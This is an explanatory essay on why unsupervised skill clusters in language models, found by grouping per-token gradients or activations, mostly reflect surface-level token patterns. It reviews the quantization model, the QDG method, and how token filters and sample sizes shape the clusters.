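# Why unsupervised skill clusters in language models mostly capture surface-level token patterns

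## Tokens, gradients and clusters: the background

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These models can now translate, add, summarise and write working code, but nobody has a complete list of the separate skills behind these abilities. Researchers can draw up a list in advance and test a model on each skill. They can also start without a list by collecting thousands of the model's individual predictions, recording something about how the model arrived at each, and using an algorithm to group similar predictions. They hope that each group will correspond to one skill.

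Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* and found that most groups consisted of cases with the same next token. In typical groups from this kind of work, the next token closes a bracket, breaks a line, continues a row of numbers or finishes a long noun. Few groups match anything a person would have put on the list. In a short talk with the same title, Michaud (2023) described the larger aim as finding the right things to understand inside a model, and granted that of the clusters "not all of them are meaningful".

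### One prediction and its loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks split up by a fixed procedure. If every word, number and sign is one token, the sentence "The total (12 + 30 = 42) is due." has twelve tokens. (Real tokenizers are less regular, and some join a closing bracket to the full stop after it.) The model predicts each of the eleven tokens after "The" from the text before it. A token in context is one of these prediction problems, made up of a stretch of text and the token that comes next. "The total (12 + 30 =" followed by "42" is one, and "The total (12 + 30 = 42" followed by ")" is another. The token that actually comes next is the target token, even if the model predicted a different one.

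The per-token loss measures how badly the model did. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the target token:

loss = −log p(target token | context)

The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. If the model gives "42" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. If it gives ")" a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 nats. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over a large body of text. This objective is older than today's models. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* to train models on single characters from Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code. Every token has equal weight in the average, so the answer to the sum, which takes some arithmetic, counts as much as the bracket after it.

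### Gradients, activations and clusters

Two tokens can have the same loss for unrelated reasons, so sorting tokens into clusters requires more information than the loss alone. A model's parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The per-token gradient is a vector with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on that token would change as the parameter changed.

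In a toy model with three parameters, the gradient might be (0.3, −0.1, 0) for the ")" in the sentence, (0.6, −0.2, 0) for a ")" in a line of code, and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for the "42". The two bracket gradients differ in length but point in the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is 1. The cosine between the gradients for the bracket in the sentence and the "42" is about −0.03, or effectively no similarity. Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's parameters should resemble each other. They therefore treated similar gradients as a sign of similar machinery, though they acknowledged that the sign was crude.

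To sort tokens into clusters, a researcher can represent each token in context by its gradient, its activations or its loss curve. Activations are the numbers that every layer computes as a text passes through the model. They differ from text to text, and a researcher can read them off at the "=" just before the model predicts "42". A loss curve is the loss on the same token at many points during training. Whichever vector the researcher uses is called the token's signature.

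A clustering algorithm takes the signatures and a measure of similarity, and sorts the signatures into groups whose members are more similar to one another than to the rest. The algorithm doesn't label the groups, so a person reads the members of a group and decides what they have in common, for example that they all seem to close a bracket. The person then treats the group as a skill cluster, meaning a group of tokens in context that have similar signatures and are read as evidence of one skill. Many clustering algorithms also require the number of groups in advance, and one set to form 400 groups will form 400 whether or not the model has 400 distinct skills.

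### Eight predictions, sorted three ways

Eight invented cases show how much depends on what "similar" means. Two of them come from the sentence about the total.

| Context | Target token | Role in the text | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(total` | ) | closes a bracket | writing code |
| `len(names` | ) | closes a bracket | writing code |
| The town (population 900 | ) | closes a bracket | describing a town |
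| The total (12 + 30 = 42 | ) | closes a bracket | arithmetic, perhaps |
| 1. flour 2. eggs 3. milk | 4 | continues a sequence | making a list |
| pages 39, 40, 41, | 42 | continues a sequence | making a list |
| 2 + 2 = | 4 | gives the result of a sum | arithmetic |
| The total (12 + 30 = | 42 | gives the result of a sum | arithmetic |

Sorting by target token puts the four brackets in one group, the two 4s in another and the two 42s in a third. Sorting by role keeps the brackets together but regroups the numbers. The "4" that numbers the next item on the shopping list joins the "42" among the page numbers, and the "4" after "2 + 2 =" joins the "42" of the total. Sorting by task splits up the brackets as well. Those in the two lines of Python belong to writing code, and the one after "population 900" belongs to describing a town. The bracket after "12 + 30 = 42" could go with the sums, because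 it is part of writing out a calculation, or it could equally be left out as ordinary punctuation.

Closing brackets are therefore poor evidence of what an algorithm has detected, because an algorithm sensitive only to the model's output would group them together, and so would one that detects what the token does. Clusters with mixed target tokens are better evidence. Michaud and colleagues found one in which the model continues numerical sequences and the targets are various numbers. They also read through the same-token clusters and judged that these usually had some coherent reason behind them beyond the shared output.

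A surface-level pattern is a regularity we can describe by the target token and its form, position or nearby text, such as a closing bracket or the next number after a run of numbers. A human-named task is an activity that people identify in advance, such as translation or arithmetic, and it usually spans many tokens.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that a task in this kind of research is a human-defined concept with no formal specification, which researchers make concrete by compiling a dataset of examples. They tested whether a model uses one mechanism for each task. For four tasks, including addition and working out to whom John gave the apple, they wrote variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each variant they located a circuit, a small part of the model that largely reproduces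 its behaviour on those examples. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit also worked on the other variant, in 86 only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret, since they may mean only that one mechanism includes the other, and no pair of addition variants failed in both directions. Still, a skill cluster that matches no named task has not necessarily failed, because the model may not use a single mechanism for that task.

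### A shared token, a nearby cue, a simple mechanism

Calling a cluster superficial can mean that its members share a target token, that a nearby cue predicts the token, or that the mechanism behind the prediction is simple. Often all three are true. For example, when "time" follows "Once upon a", the target never varies, the cue comes immediately before it, and remembering the phrase is enough to predict it. But each property can also hold without the other two.

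Cases where the next token is a line break have little in common besides that token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of passages with lines of at most 50 characters, both of which stop after the words "also called". In one passage the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters. In the other it is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. Since the words just before the prediction are the same in both, the model has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line, the document's line width, and the length of the word that would otherwise come next.

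In sums, only the nearby cue is present. In the text "2534 + 7261 = ", an example from Michaud and colleagues, the last few tokens contain everything needed to predict the answer, but the answer changes from sum to sum, and memorising answers for numbers of this size is very inefficient. The surface description "a number after an equals sign" identifies such cases but does not specify the number.

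A simple mechanism can choose between several target tokens based on a distant cue. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, so there are two possible targets. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a circuit for this choice with only 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. It detects the opening mark and its type, then copies the type to the place where the text must close. The two marks can be far apart. Karpathy and colleagues had earlier found a cell in one of their networks that kept track of quotations of about 230 characters, although their training method passed error signals back over only 100. Gao and colleagues found their small circuit in a model where they had forced most of the weights to zero. In an ordinary model with a comparable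 loss, the circuits for their test tasks were roughly sixteen times as large, so a mechanism's simplicity depends on the model as well as on the pattern.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a language model's predictions with those of rules based on nearby tokens. Each rule keeps some of the most recent tokens, ignores or blanks out others, and predicts from counts of what followed in the training data. The best-fitting rule had the same top choice as the model on 79 per cent of predictions for a collection of simple children's stories, and 68 per cent for Wikipedia. But Nguyen selects that rule after seeing the model's prediction, from sets of up to 378 rules, and he calls the result a description, not an explanation. The agreement shows that a short cue would often have been enough to make the same prediction. It doesn't show that the model does something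 simple, how it reached its choice, or how it would select a rule to follow.

### The model, the text or the method

Clusters may mostly capture surface-level patterns because models are organized around them. Michaud and colleagues conjecture that a model's abilities consist of quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks. If most quanta are as small as knowing to close a bracket, and a task such as translation draws on a great many of them, then clusters of bracket predictions reflect the model's actual units. In that case, the same clusters should appear whether the signatures are gradients, activations or loss curves, and they should appear again in a fresh sample of text. Disabling the part of the model behind one cluster should disrupt the predictions in that cluster and leave most others intact.

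The surface-level clusters may come from the text rather than from the model or the clustering method. If most tokens in ordinary writing and code are surface-level cases, even a faultless method will return mostly surface-level clusters, whatever else the model can do. In that case, with the same model and method, a sample with more sums and fewer brackets should yield more clusters of sums, and clustering the text alone, without the model, should produce nearly the same clusters.

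*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It takes next tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently, and finds the shortest stretch of preceding context that still gives the right answer. For 75 to 80 per cent of these predictions, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents of several thousand tokens. This support is weaker than it looks, because 96 tokens make a fair-sized paragraph, with room for a sum, a sentence and its translation, or several lines of fixed width. The shortest stretch it tried was 32 tokens, so the figures don't show whether the cue was in the previous word or three lines up. The paper also excludes every token that the model got wrong or was unsure of, which probably leaves out many of the harder cases.

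Finally, the method may favour surface-level patterns. Researchers must choose which tokens to include, which signature to compute and how to compare signatures, and any of these choices could make patterns such as brackets easier to detect than others. If so, changing one step while keeping the same model and text should change the kind of cluster that comes out, and there are signs that it does. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, tried to recover the known skills in an artificial dataset. Accuracy was about 25 points when they clustered by a pretrained model's internal vectors, 38 with the vectors of a model they had trained on the data, and 61 with a record of how models performed on each example at many moments across ten training runs.

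The skills in that dataset were artificial, so the scores don't show whether weaker signatures lean towards surface-level patterns in particular. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) is more relevant because it uses English text. Clustering plain loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. Clustering with POLCA, a method that splits the change in each token's loss into parts due to movement along chosen directions in parameter space, found a similar skill and others. However, the printed evidence for each cluster is thin, consisting of the three examples nearest its centre.

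All three explanations can be true at once. A model may have a distinct part for closing brackets, brackets may be common in the text, and a method that keeps only confident predictions may keep nearly all the bracket predictions. A list of clusters cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because all three would produce much the same list. Finding out requires changing the model, the text or one step of the method while keeping the other two fixed.

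## Clustering gradients: the 2023 method and what its clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why language models' average loss falls smoothly as they grow, following a power law, while particular abilities can appear quite suddenly at a certain size. They proposed that a model learns quanta one at a time, starting with those that are useful most often. Each new quantum suddenly improves the few predictions that need it, and the average over many small jumps looks smooth. Suppose the kth most useful quantum matters to a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). The loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta then exceeds the lowest it could reach by an amount proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss should fall with model size at the same exponent α. For Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes,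 they measured an exponent of 0.083, which means that each doubling in size cuts the loss by about 6 per cent. The frequencies of the quanta should then follow a power law with exponent 1.083. This theory doesn't identify individual quanta, so they devised a method for finding some, called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG).

### From 10,000 tokens to 400 clusters

QDG needs a gradient for every token it sorts, and each gradient has millions of entries. Michaud and colleagues therefore used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took their tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the large collection of text on which Pythia was trained, and kept only those where the model's loss was below 0.1 nats. At that loss the model gives the target token a probability of more than 0.9. They reasoned that nobody can group predictions by mechanism if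 the model has no working mechanism for them, and they suspected that very low losses were more common among monogenic tokens, whose prediction depends on a single quantum. (The filter also tilts the sample towards predictable text.)

They also removed some tokens that language models can easily predict by induction, which here means copying what followed the same sequence earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and QDG had trouble clustering them together in early trials. They dropped any token that completed a run of three tokens already seen in the context, though they admitted that this filter was not very thorough. They then chose 10,000 of the remaining tokens.

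For each of these they computed the gradient of the loss, but only for the parameters inside the model's attention and MLP layers, which do most of the computation between input and output. They left out three kinds of parameter:

- The embedding parameters turn each input token into a vector. There are a great many of them, and their gradients may carry more information about the input than about what the model does with it.
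- The unembedding parameters turn the model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. The same objection applies, with the output in place of the input.
- The layer-norm parameters rescale activations between steps. In toy experiments their gradients seemed to contain less information about clusters.

The method next normalizes each gradient by dividing it by its own length. In the three-parameter example from the previous section, the bracket gradients (0.3, −0.1, 0) and (0.6, −0.2, 0) both become (0.95, −0.32, 0). A token that the model predicts with probability 0.999 usually has a much shorter gradient than one it predicts with probability 0.91. Normalization removes this difference in length, so the gradients are compared only by direction.

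The cosine between two normalized gradients is the sum of the products of their entries. With 10,000 tokens there are about 50 million pairs, and the computation took a few hours on one high-end graphics processor. QDG then converts each cosine into an angular similarity, which runs from 0 to 1:

angular similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π

Two gradients score 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. In the toy example, the gradients for the bracket and the "42" have a cosine of −0.03, so they score about 0.49.

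Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points in a network, with the angular similarities as the strengths of the links, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It computes the leading eigenvectors of a rescaled version of the similarity matrix, usually one per requested cluster. Each token's entries in those eigenvectors become its new coordinates, and tokens with similar patterns of links end up close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then assigns the tokens to clusters. It places a set number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

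Michaud and colleagues asked for 400 clusters in the run from which they drew their examples, so the average cluster has 25 tokens. Two features of the procedure make imprecise clusters likely. First, it must assign every token to a cluster, even a token that fits none of them. Second, unrelated tokens score 0.5 rather than 0, so a token in an average cluster has moderately strong links to the 9,975 tokens outside it. Even if it matched the other 24 tokens in its cluster perfectly, those outside would supply more than 99 per cent of its total link strength. The algorithm can still find groups because it responds to differences from this common background, but it could easily miss a small group with weak similarities.

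The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that predicting the token involves only one quantum. The paper describes this assumption as probably unrealistic.

### What came out

The opening figure of the 2023 paper shows two clusters. Cluster 50 contains numerical sequences with various numbers as targets. Michaud and colleagues describe cluster 100 as cases where the model predicts line breaks in text with a limited line length. All the targets in cluster 100 are the same, but this can't fully explain the grouping, because line breaks also end paragraphs, headings and statements in code. Confirming this would require checking which clusters contain the sample's other line breaks.

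The researchers judged from their own reading that most clusters share a target token, but usually for a coherent reason. They do not report how many clusters were coherent, or compare the clusters with groups made by sorting tokens only by target. That comparison would matter because someone who read 25 randomly chosen closing brackets from the Pile might also find a coherent reason to group them, such as that each one closes something.

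They ran QDG again on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, with the same numbers of tokens and clusters. This time they accepted any token with a loss below 1 bit, which only requires the model to give the target a probability above one half. The paper shows four of the 400 clusters:

| Cluster | Description in the paper | Target tokens in the examples |
|---|---|---|
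| 11 | predicting the correct noun | "sun", "door", "wagon", "sw", "letter" |
| 31 | "time" after "Once upon a" | "time" |
| 75 | comma after a temporal phrase | comma |
| 77 | beginning of a quotation | opening quotation mark |

Three of these clusters capture simple surface-level patterns. Cluster 75 collects commas after phrases such as "All of a sudden" and "Finally", and cluster 77 collects quotation marks after phrases such as "Jack answered". Only cluster 11 depends on what happened earlier in the story. In one example, Lily asks whether she may touch the sunflower, her mother refuses, and the next day Lily rides her bike past the sunflower. The target is "sun", the first part of that last "sunflower". The target differs between examples, but it always names something the story has already mentioned.

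It is less clear how much understanding that requires. In four of the five printed examples, the target and the word just before it have already appeared side by side. In one, Tim is happy to have "his wagon" back, and the target is "wagon" in the next sentence, where he puts "his wagon" somewhere. A model could get this right by copying the word that last followed "his". Copying would fail in the example where Lily and Ben "went to the park" and saw ducks and swans, and Lily later asks whether she can give some bread "to the" swans. A model that only copied what last followed "to the" would predict "park". TinyStories-33M gave "sw", the beginning of "swans", a probability above one half, so it must have used more of the context than the last two words. Cluster 11 therefore seems to mix copying with something closer to working out which noun fits.

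In an essay of 12 January 2026, Michaud wrote that the examples on display had been cherry-picked, that some of the clusters are incoherent, and that most of the rest are simpler patterns. This doesn't contradict the 2023 paper, but it makes the published examples weaker evidence of what the method usually finds. Number sequences, fixed-width text and the choice of the right noun show the best that QDG can do. A typical cluster captures something simpler, such as the comma after "Finally".

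### A control with known subtasks

Nobody knows the true list of skills for natural text, so nobody can check the clusters against it. Michaud and colleagues therefore also tried QDG on multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem whose list of skills they had set themselves.

Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. In the version they used, the first part has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and that bit identifies which of 500 subtasks the network must solve. The second part has 100 task bits. Each subtask uses its own fixed set of three task bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. For example, if control bit 2 is on and its subtask uses bits 4, 19 and 73, the other 97 task bits are irrelevant. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.4, so the most common subtask accounts for about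 a third of all inputs and the hundredth most common for roughly one in 1,800.

The researchers trained a small network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, then applied QDG to 10,000 inputs on which its loss was close to zero. When they arranged the similarity matrix by true subtask, inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than inputs from different subtasks. This is the most direct support for the idea behind the method. Shared outputs alone can't explain the result, because the 500 subtasks have only two possible answers, odd and even. In this network, the gradients carried information about which computation the network was performing.

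The clusters themselves did less well. To check them, the researchers sorted the clusters from largest to smallest and plotted size against rank on logarithmic scales. If each cluster matched exactly one subtask, the points would lie along a line with a slope of −1.4, and a cluster at ten times the rank would be 25 times smaller. The measured slope was about −1.1, which corresponds to a cluster only about 13 times smaller, so QDG had made the clusters too equal in size. It may have split common subtasks, merged rare ones, or done both; the slope alone doesn't show which. The paper also doesn't report how many inputs were grouped with others of the same subtask, so a reader can't tell whether the clusters were nearly right or badly mixed. An algorithm that grouped some inputs by subtask and others by answer could produce the same slope.

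A second simulation, which used no neural network, explored how far the clustering step distorts such slopes. The researchers drew a random centre for each of 1,000 imaginary subtasks and scattered artificial gradients around it, with more of them for common subtasks than for rare ones. They varied the number of dimensions, the amount of noise and the number of clusters. The results looked most like those from the language model when the dimension was high and the noise was large, with a standard deviation of 2 around centres whose own standard deviation was 1. With those settings, the expected cosine between two gradients from the same subtask is only about 0.2. If language model gradients are similar, tokens that depend on the same quantum share only a faint common direction, and individual cluster assignments are unreliable.

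In this simulation, the slope of the cluster sizes tracked the true exponent with an error of about 0.2. Michaud and colleagues then measured the slope for the language model. Because nothing determines the right number of clusters in advance, they repeated the clustering with many different numbers and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. The slope was about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that their theory predicted. They judged the gap of 0.16 to be within the margin of error from the simulation and said they were encouraged.

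In the sparse parity control, the error was 0.3, larger than the margin, and it made the slope too shallow. If the same bias affected the language model, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction. The cluster sizes are therefore too uncertain to support the theory, but they do not count against it either, because the bias may well differ between a one-layer network and a language model.

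The control also leaves out what makes natural text difficult, because every input in sparse parity has exactly one subtask and the subtasks have no parts in common. A language model's predictions may not divide so neatly. Michaud and colleagues found that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which would fit predictions that draw on several quanta. The experiment shows that gradients can reveal discrete subtasks when a network has learned them, but it cannot show that a language model has learned any or that a cluster of closing brackets is one of them.

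### More tokens and other signatures

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reused the clustering step for a different purpose, to explain a model's behaviour without deciding beforehand which behaviours to study. Their procedure clusters tokens in context, then looks for the circuit behind each cluster, and they applied it to thousands of clusters. Michaud was a co-author, and they used the same small Pythia model, usually called Pythia-70M, where the 70M includes the embedding parameters.

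They changed several steps. Their filter for copied text was stricter: it excluded a token if the same token had already followed the same previous token earlier in the context. This rule would have removed four of the five printed examples from the TinyStories noun cluster. They also tried several signatures. Some were activations, either taken directly from the model or rewritten by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained to express activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

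Others were indirect effects, which measure how much a prediction depends on each part of the model. A feature's indirect effect is the change in the loss on the target token when that feature is set to zero. Computing this for every feature would take too long, so they estimated it from each feature's activation and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Unlike an activation alone, an indirect effect reflects whether a feature matters to the target as well as whether it is present. For example, a feature that detects the language of a document might be strongly active throughout a French text but have little influence on the prediction of the next closing bracket.

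They kept parameter gradients as another option but worked at a larger scale. Spectral clustering was impractical because it would have required comparing all pairs among 100,000 tokens, so they used k-means alone. They also compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection. Each number is a sum of randomly chosen gradient entries, some with their signs reversed, and each parameter contributes to 32 of these sums on average. Such projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so similar gradients should stay similar.

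| Run | Tokens | Loss below | Signature | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, the Pile | 10,000 | 0.1 nats | gradients | spectral |
| Michaud and colleagues, TinyStories | 10,000 | 1 bit | gradients | spectral |
| Marks and colleagues, activations and effects | 8,192 | 0.1 or 0.3 nats | activations or indirect effects | spectral |
| Marks and colleagues, gradients | 100,000 | 0.1 or 0.3 nats | compressed gradients | k-means |

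For the spectral runs, they chose the number of clusters that produced the most clusters with members from more than one context. This is a sensible guard against clusters that only collect tokens from a single document, but it doesn't favour human-named tasks over surface-level patterns, since a cluster of commas from a hundred documents would also count.

The two clusters that the paper examines in detail resemble earlier ones. In cluster 382, the model continues sequences of numbers, much as in the 2023 cluster. In cluster 475, the next token is always "to" before a verb, as in "They were excited to" or "They asked us to". This cluster again has a single target token and a coherent basis, in this case a grammatical one. Marks and colleagues chose these examples from thousands of clusters, so the examples don't show how many of the rest are coherent. They published an interface for browsing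 all the clusters and called evaluating clusters and circuits an important open problem. Without an agreed way to score clusters, it is hard to say whether any of their signatures improved on the original gradients.

The circuits show something that lists of examples can't, which is that each of the two clusters involves several mechanisms, though each looked at first like the work of one. In the number cluster, the model first recognises particular number tokens such as "3", and then forms a broader representation that also covers "iii" and "Three". Some features in a middle layer advance many different numbers and letters to the next in order. Others respond only to a specific repeated pattern, such as a "3" that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. After "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3" and then "Chapter", the two kinds of feature combine to produce "4". Earlier researchers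 had studied both mechanisms with examples they selected by hand, but the clustering led to them without hand selection. That counts in favour of the approach, even if continuing a list is not a very impressive skill.

The circuit for "to" has two routes. One detects words that can come directly before an infinitive, such as "excited". The other detects an object that can come between the verb and the infinitive, such as "us" in "They asked us to". The routes stay partly separate until the model's last layer, where both affect the output.

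These two cases may differ. Marks and colleagues calculate a circuit by averaging the effects of features over all the contexts in a cluster, so a circuit can contain two mechanisms either because every prediction uses both or because half the predictions use one and half use the other. In the chapter example, a single prediction appears to depend on both kinds of feature, so the token itself is polygenic. The examples for "to" suggest that the cluster combines two kinds of sentence, each with its own mechanism, united by the next word. If so, cluster 475 corresponds to one output and one rule of English grammar, but to at least two mechanisms in the model.

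## How the choice of tokens favours predictable text

Before comparing gradients, Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted confidently and dropped some that it could have copied from earlier in the text. Both steps affect the result, because a skill cannot form a cluster if the sample contains none of its tokens.

### What a limit on the loss lets through

The limits of 0.1 nats for the Pile and 1 bit for TinyStories keep only target tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 90 and 50 per cent respectively. A model can be that confident only where the text leaves little choice, and this affects even the parts of a single word. The tokenizer in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". A writer on physics could have used many other words there, so the loss on "wa" will usually be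 high. After "wa" and "vel", hardly anything except "ength" can follow. The filter therefore usually removes the token that reflects the choice of word and keeps the ending. It also keeps closing brackets and most of a standard copyright notice, which are similarly predictable.

A token that was an open-ended choice fails the filter, however skilled the model is. Suppose the English translation of a French sentence could begin with any of four equally good words. Pythia has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of 15.6 bits. A perfect translator would give each of the four words a probability of one quarter and have a loss of 2 bits. Knowing French reduces the loss by 13.6 bits, yet the token still fails both limits. Translated words can still enter the sample near the end of a sentence, where the earlier words determine what must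 follow. Those are also the words that a reader is most likely to attribute to grammar or a set phrase.

Michaud and colleagues wanted only tokens for which the model has a working mechanism. That is a good reason to exclude tokens for which it has none, but it doesn't require 90 per cent confidence. In the translation example, the model uses many working mechanisms and still has a loss of 2 bits. Michaud and colleagues also expected low-loss tokens to be monogenic more often. That may be true on average, but a loss can also be low because several quanta have each reduced it. Pythia-70M's prediction of the chapter number, which came from a sample with a similar limit on the loss, looks like an example of this.

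### Easy tokens are the most common

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models and models later in training reached them on a larger share of tokens. But these tokens add little to the mean loss. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the target a probability between 3 per cent and 0.1 per cent. A single token at 5 bits adds as much to the total as 35 tokens just under the 0.1-nat limit.

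The skills behind the easy tokens may still be important. If training cut the loss on a closing bracket from 5 bits to 0.05, the model gained a great deal from learning to close brackets, but the remaining loss doesn't show that gain. Also, not every token with a loss of 5 to 10 bits involves an interesting skill. Many are probably details that no reader could guess, such as the surname of someone the text has not yet mentioned. The filter removes these along with the tokens on which the model has made partial progress.

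In the sparse parity problem, a network has either solved a subtask or it hasn't, so the losses fall into two separate groups. Michaud and colleagues point out that language model losses don't divide this way. The limit of 0.1 nats therefore doesn't mark a natural boundary between predictions the model can make and those it can't.

The selection of tokens also depends on the size of the model. The small Pythia model that QDG used is unlikely to give the answer to "2534 + 7261 = " a probability of 90 per cent, so such sums would rarely be selected. A larger model might reach that probability on many of them, so the same text and the same limit could produce a sample with more arithmetic.

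### Where models make their choices

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about what the filter leaves out. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on problems from a mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of the model's prediction for each of more than a million tokens. Entropy is the expected loss under the model's own probabilities. It is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

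About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model gave a single token a probability of more than 99.8 per cent. Nearly all of these would pass QDG's limit on the loss. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Those with the highest included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often introduce a new step or a change of direction.

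The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and updating the models using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with updates from every token, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better, by 11 points on the 2025 competition. Performance fell markedly when they trained on only the other four fifths. A low-loss filter would therefore tend to exclude most of the tokens that mattered most for learning to solve these problems.

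Reversing the filter to select uncertain tokens would not necessarily produce clusters of recognisable tasks. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens by their function in a solution. More than half of them were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected differences in phrasing or calculation that didn't change the overall approach, so a sample of uncertain tokens would probably contain a lot of arbitrary wording.

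Both papers also study text that models wrote while solving problems, which differs from the web pages, emails and code in the Pile. Low-entropy tokens aren't necessarily trivial. In a worked solution, many confident predictions carry out a step the model has already chosen, so the result of a sum may be easy to predict for a model that can add.

### What the copying filter hides

Induction heads are the parts of a language model that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, counted how often such copying could work in 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. In 31.7 per cent of cases, the target and the token before it had already appeared side by side in the same context. Also accepting similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, raised the share to 52.5 per cent, though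 the researchers warn that this looser rule may count tokens that have little to do with copying.

QDG's rule is narrower, because it removes a token only if it completes a run of three tokens that has appeared before. In "She fed the cat. He likes the cat", the pair "the cat" repeats but "likes the cat" does not, so the second "cat" stays in the sample even though copying would predict it. Every repeated run of three ends in a repeated pair, so in comparable text QDG's rule must remove a smaller share of tokens than the rule based on pairs. The share removed could be higher among confidently predicted tokens than in the text as a whole, because copying is one thing that makes a token easy to predict.

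To find out how much models rely on copying, Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model, leaving every copyable token out of the loss. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random raised the loss only to 2.70. Copying is therefore a large part of what a language model does, and QDG's filter keeps much of it out of the clusters. If the clusters contain few repeated names or lines of code, we can learn little from that about how well the model handles them.

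A model trained without copyable tokens can still learn other skills that depend on the context. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model sees a few examples and must produce a new answer, such as "Cairo" for Egypt after examples that pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. The model trained without copyable tokens averaged 19.5 per cent, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the model trained without copyable tokens scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. This suggests that such tasks don't depend on strong copying, although most of the comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

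The filter also removed some of the best material for testing QDG. Induction heads are among the best-understood mechanisms in language models, and they help predict many different tokens. If similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism, copied tokens should cluster together even when one target is "cat" and another is a variable name. QDG's early trouble with copied tokens counts against the idea that gradients group tokens by mechanism, but Michaud and colleagues give no figures for those trials, and the failure may have been partial.

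### How many examples a rare skill gets

Even without either filter, 10,000 tokens may be too few to reveal most skills. If skill frequencies follow the quantization theory's power law, with the exponent of 1.083 for Pythia, a sample of N tokens should contain this many cases of the kth most common skill:

expected cases of skill k = N × k^−1.083 / ζ(1.083)

Here ζ(1.083) is the sum of k^−1.083 over all k, about 12.6, which makes the shares add up to one. The table applies the formula to QDG's sample, the 100,000 tokens in the later gradient clustering by Marks and colleagues, and a sample of 780,000 tokens.

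| Rank of the skill | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 780,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 790 | 7,900 | 62,000 |
| 10th | 65 | 650 | 5,100 |
| 100th | 5 | 54 | 420 |
| 1,000th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 35 |

These figures are calculated from the theory's assumptions that skills are discrete, that each token depends on one skill, and that skill frequencies follow this power law. Only about 24 skills would then have 25 or more cases among 10,000 tokens, and 25 is the average cluster size when QDG forms 400 clusters. About 57 per cent of the tokens would depend on skills that are each expected to appear less than once in the sample. QDG must still assign those tokens to clusters, so it would have to group them by something other than a shared skill. This could explain some of the incoherent clusters, and perhaps some of those whose members share a target token.

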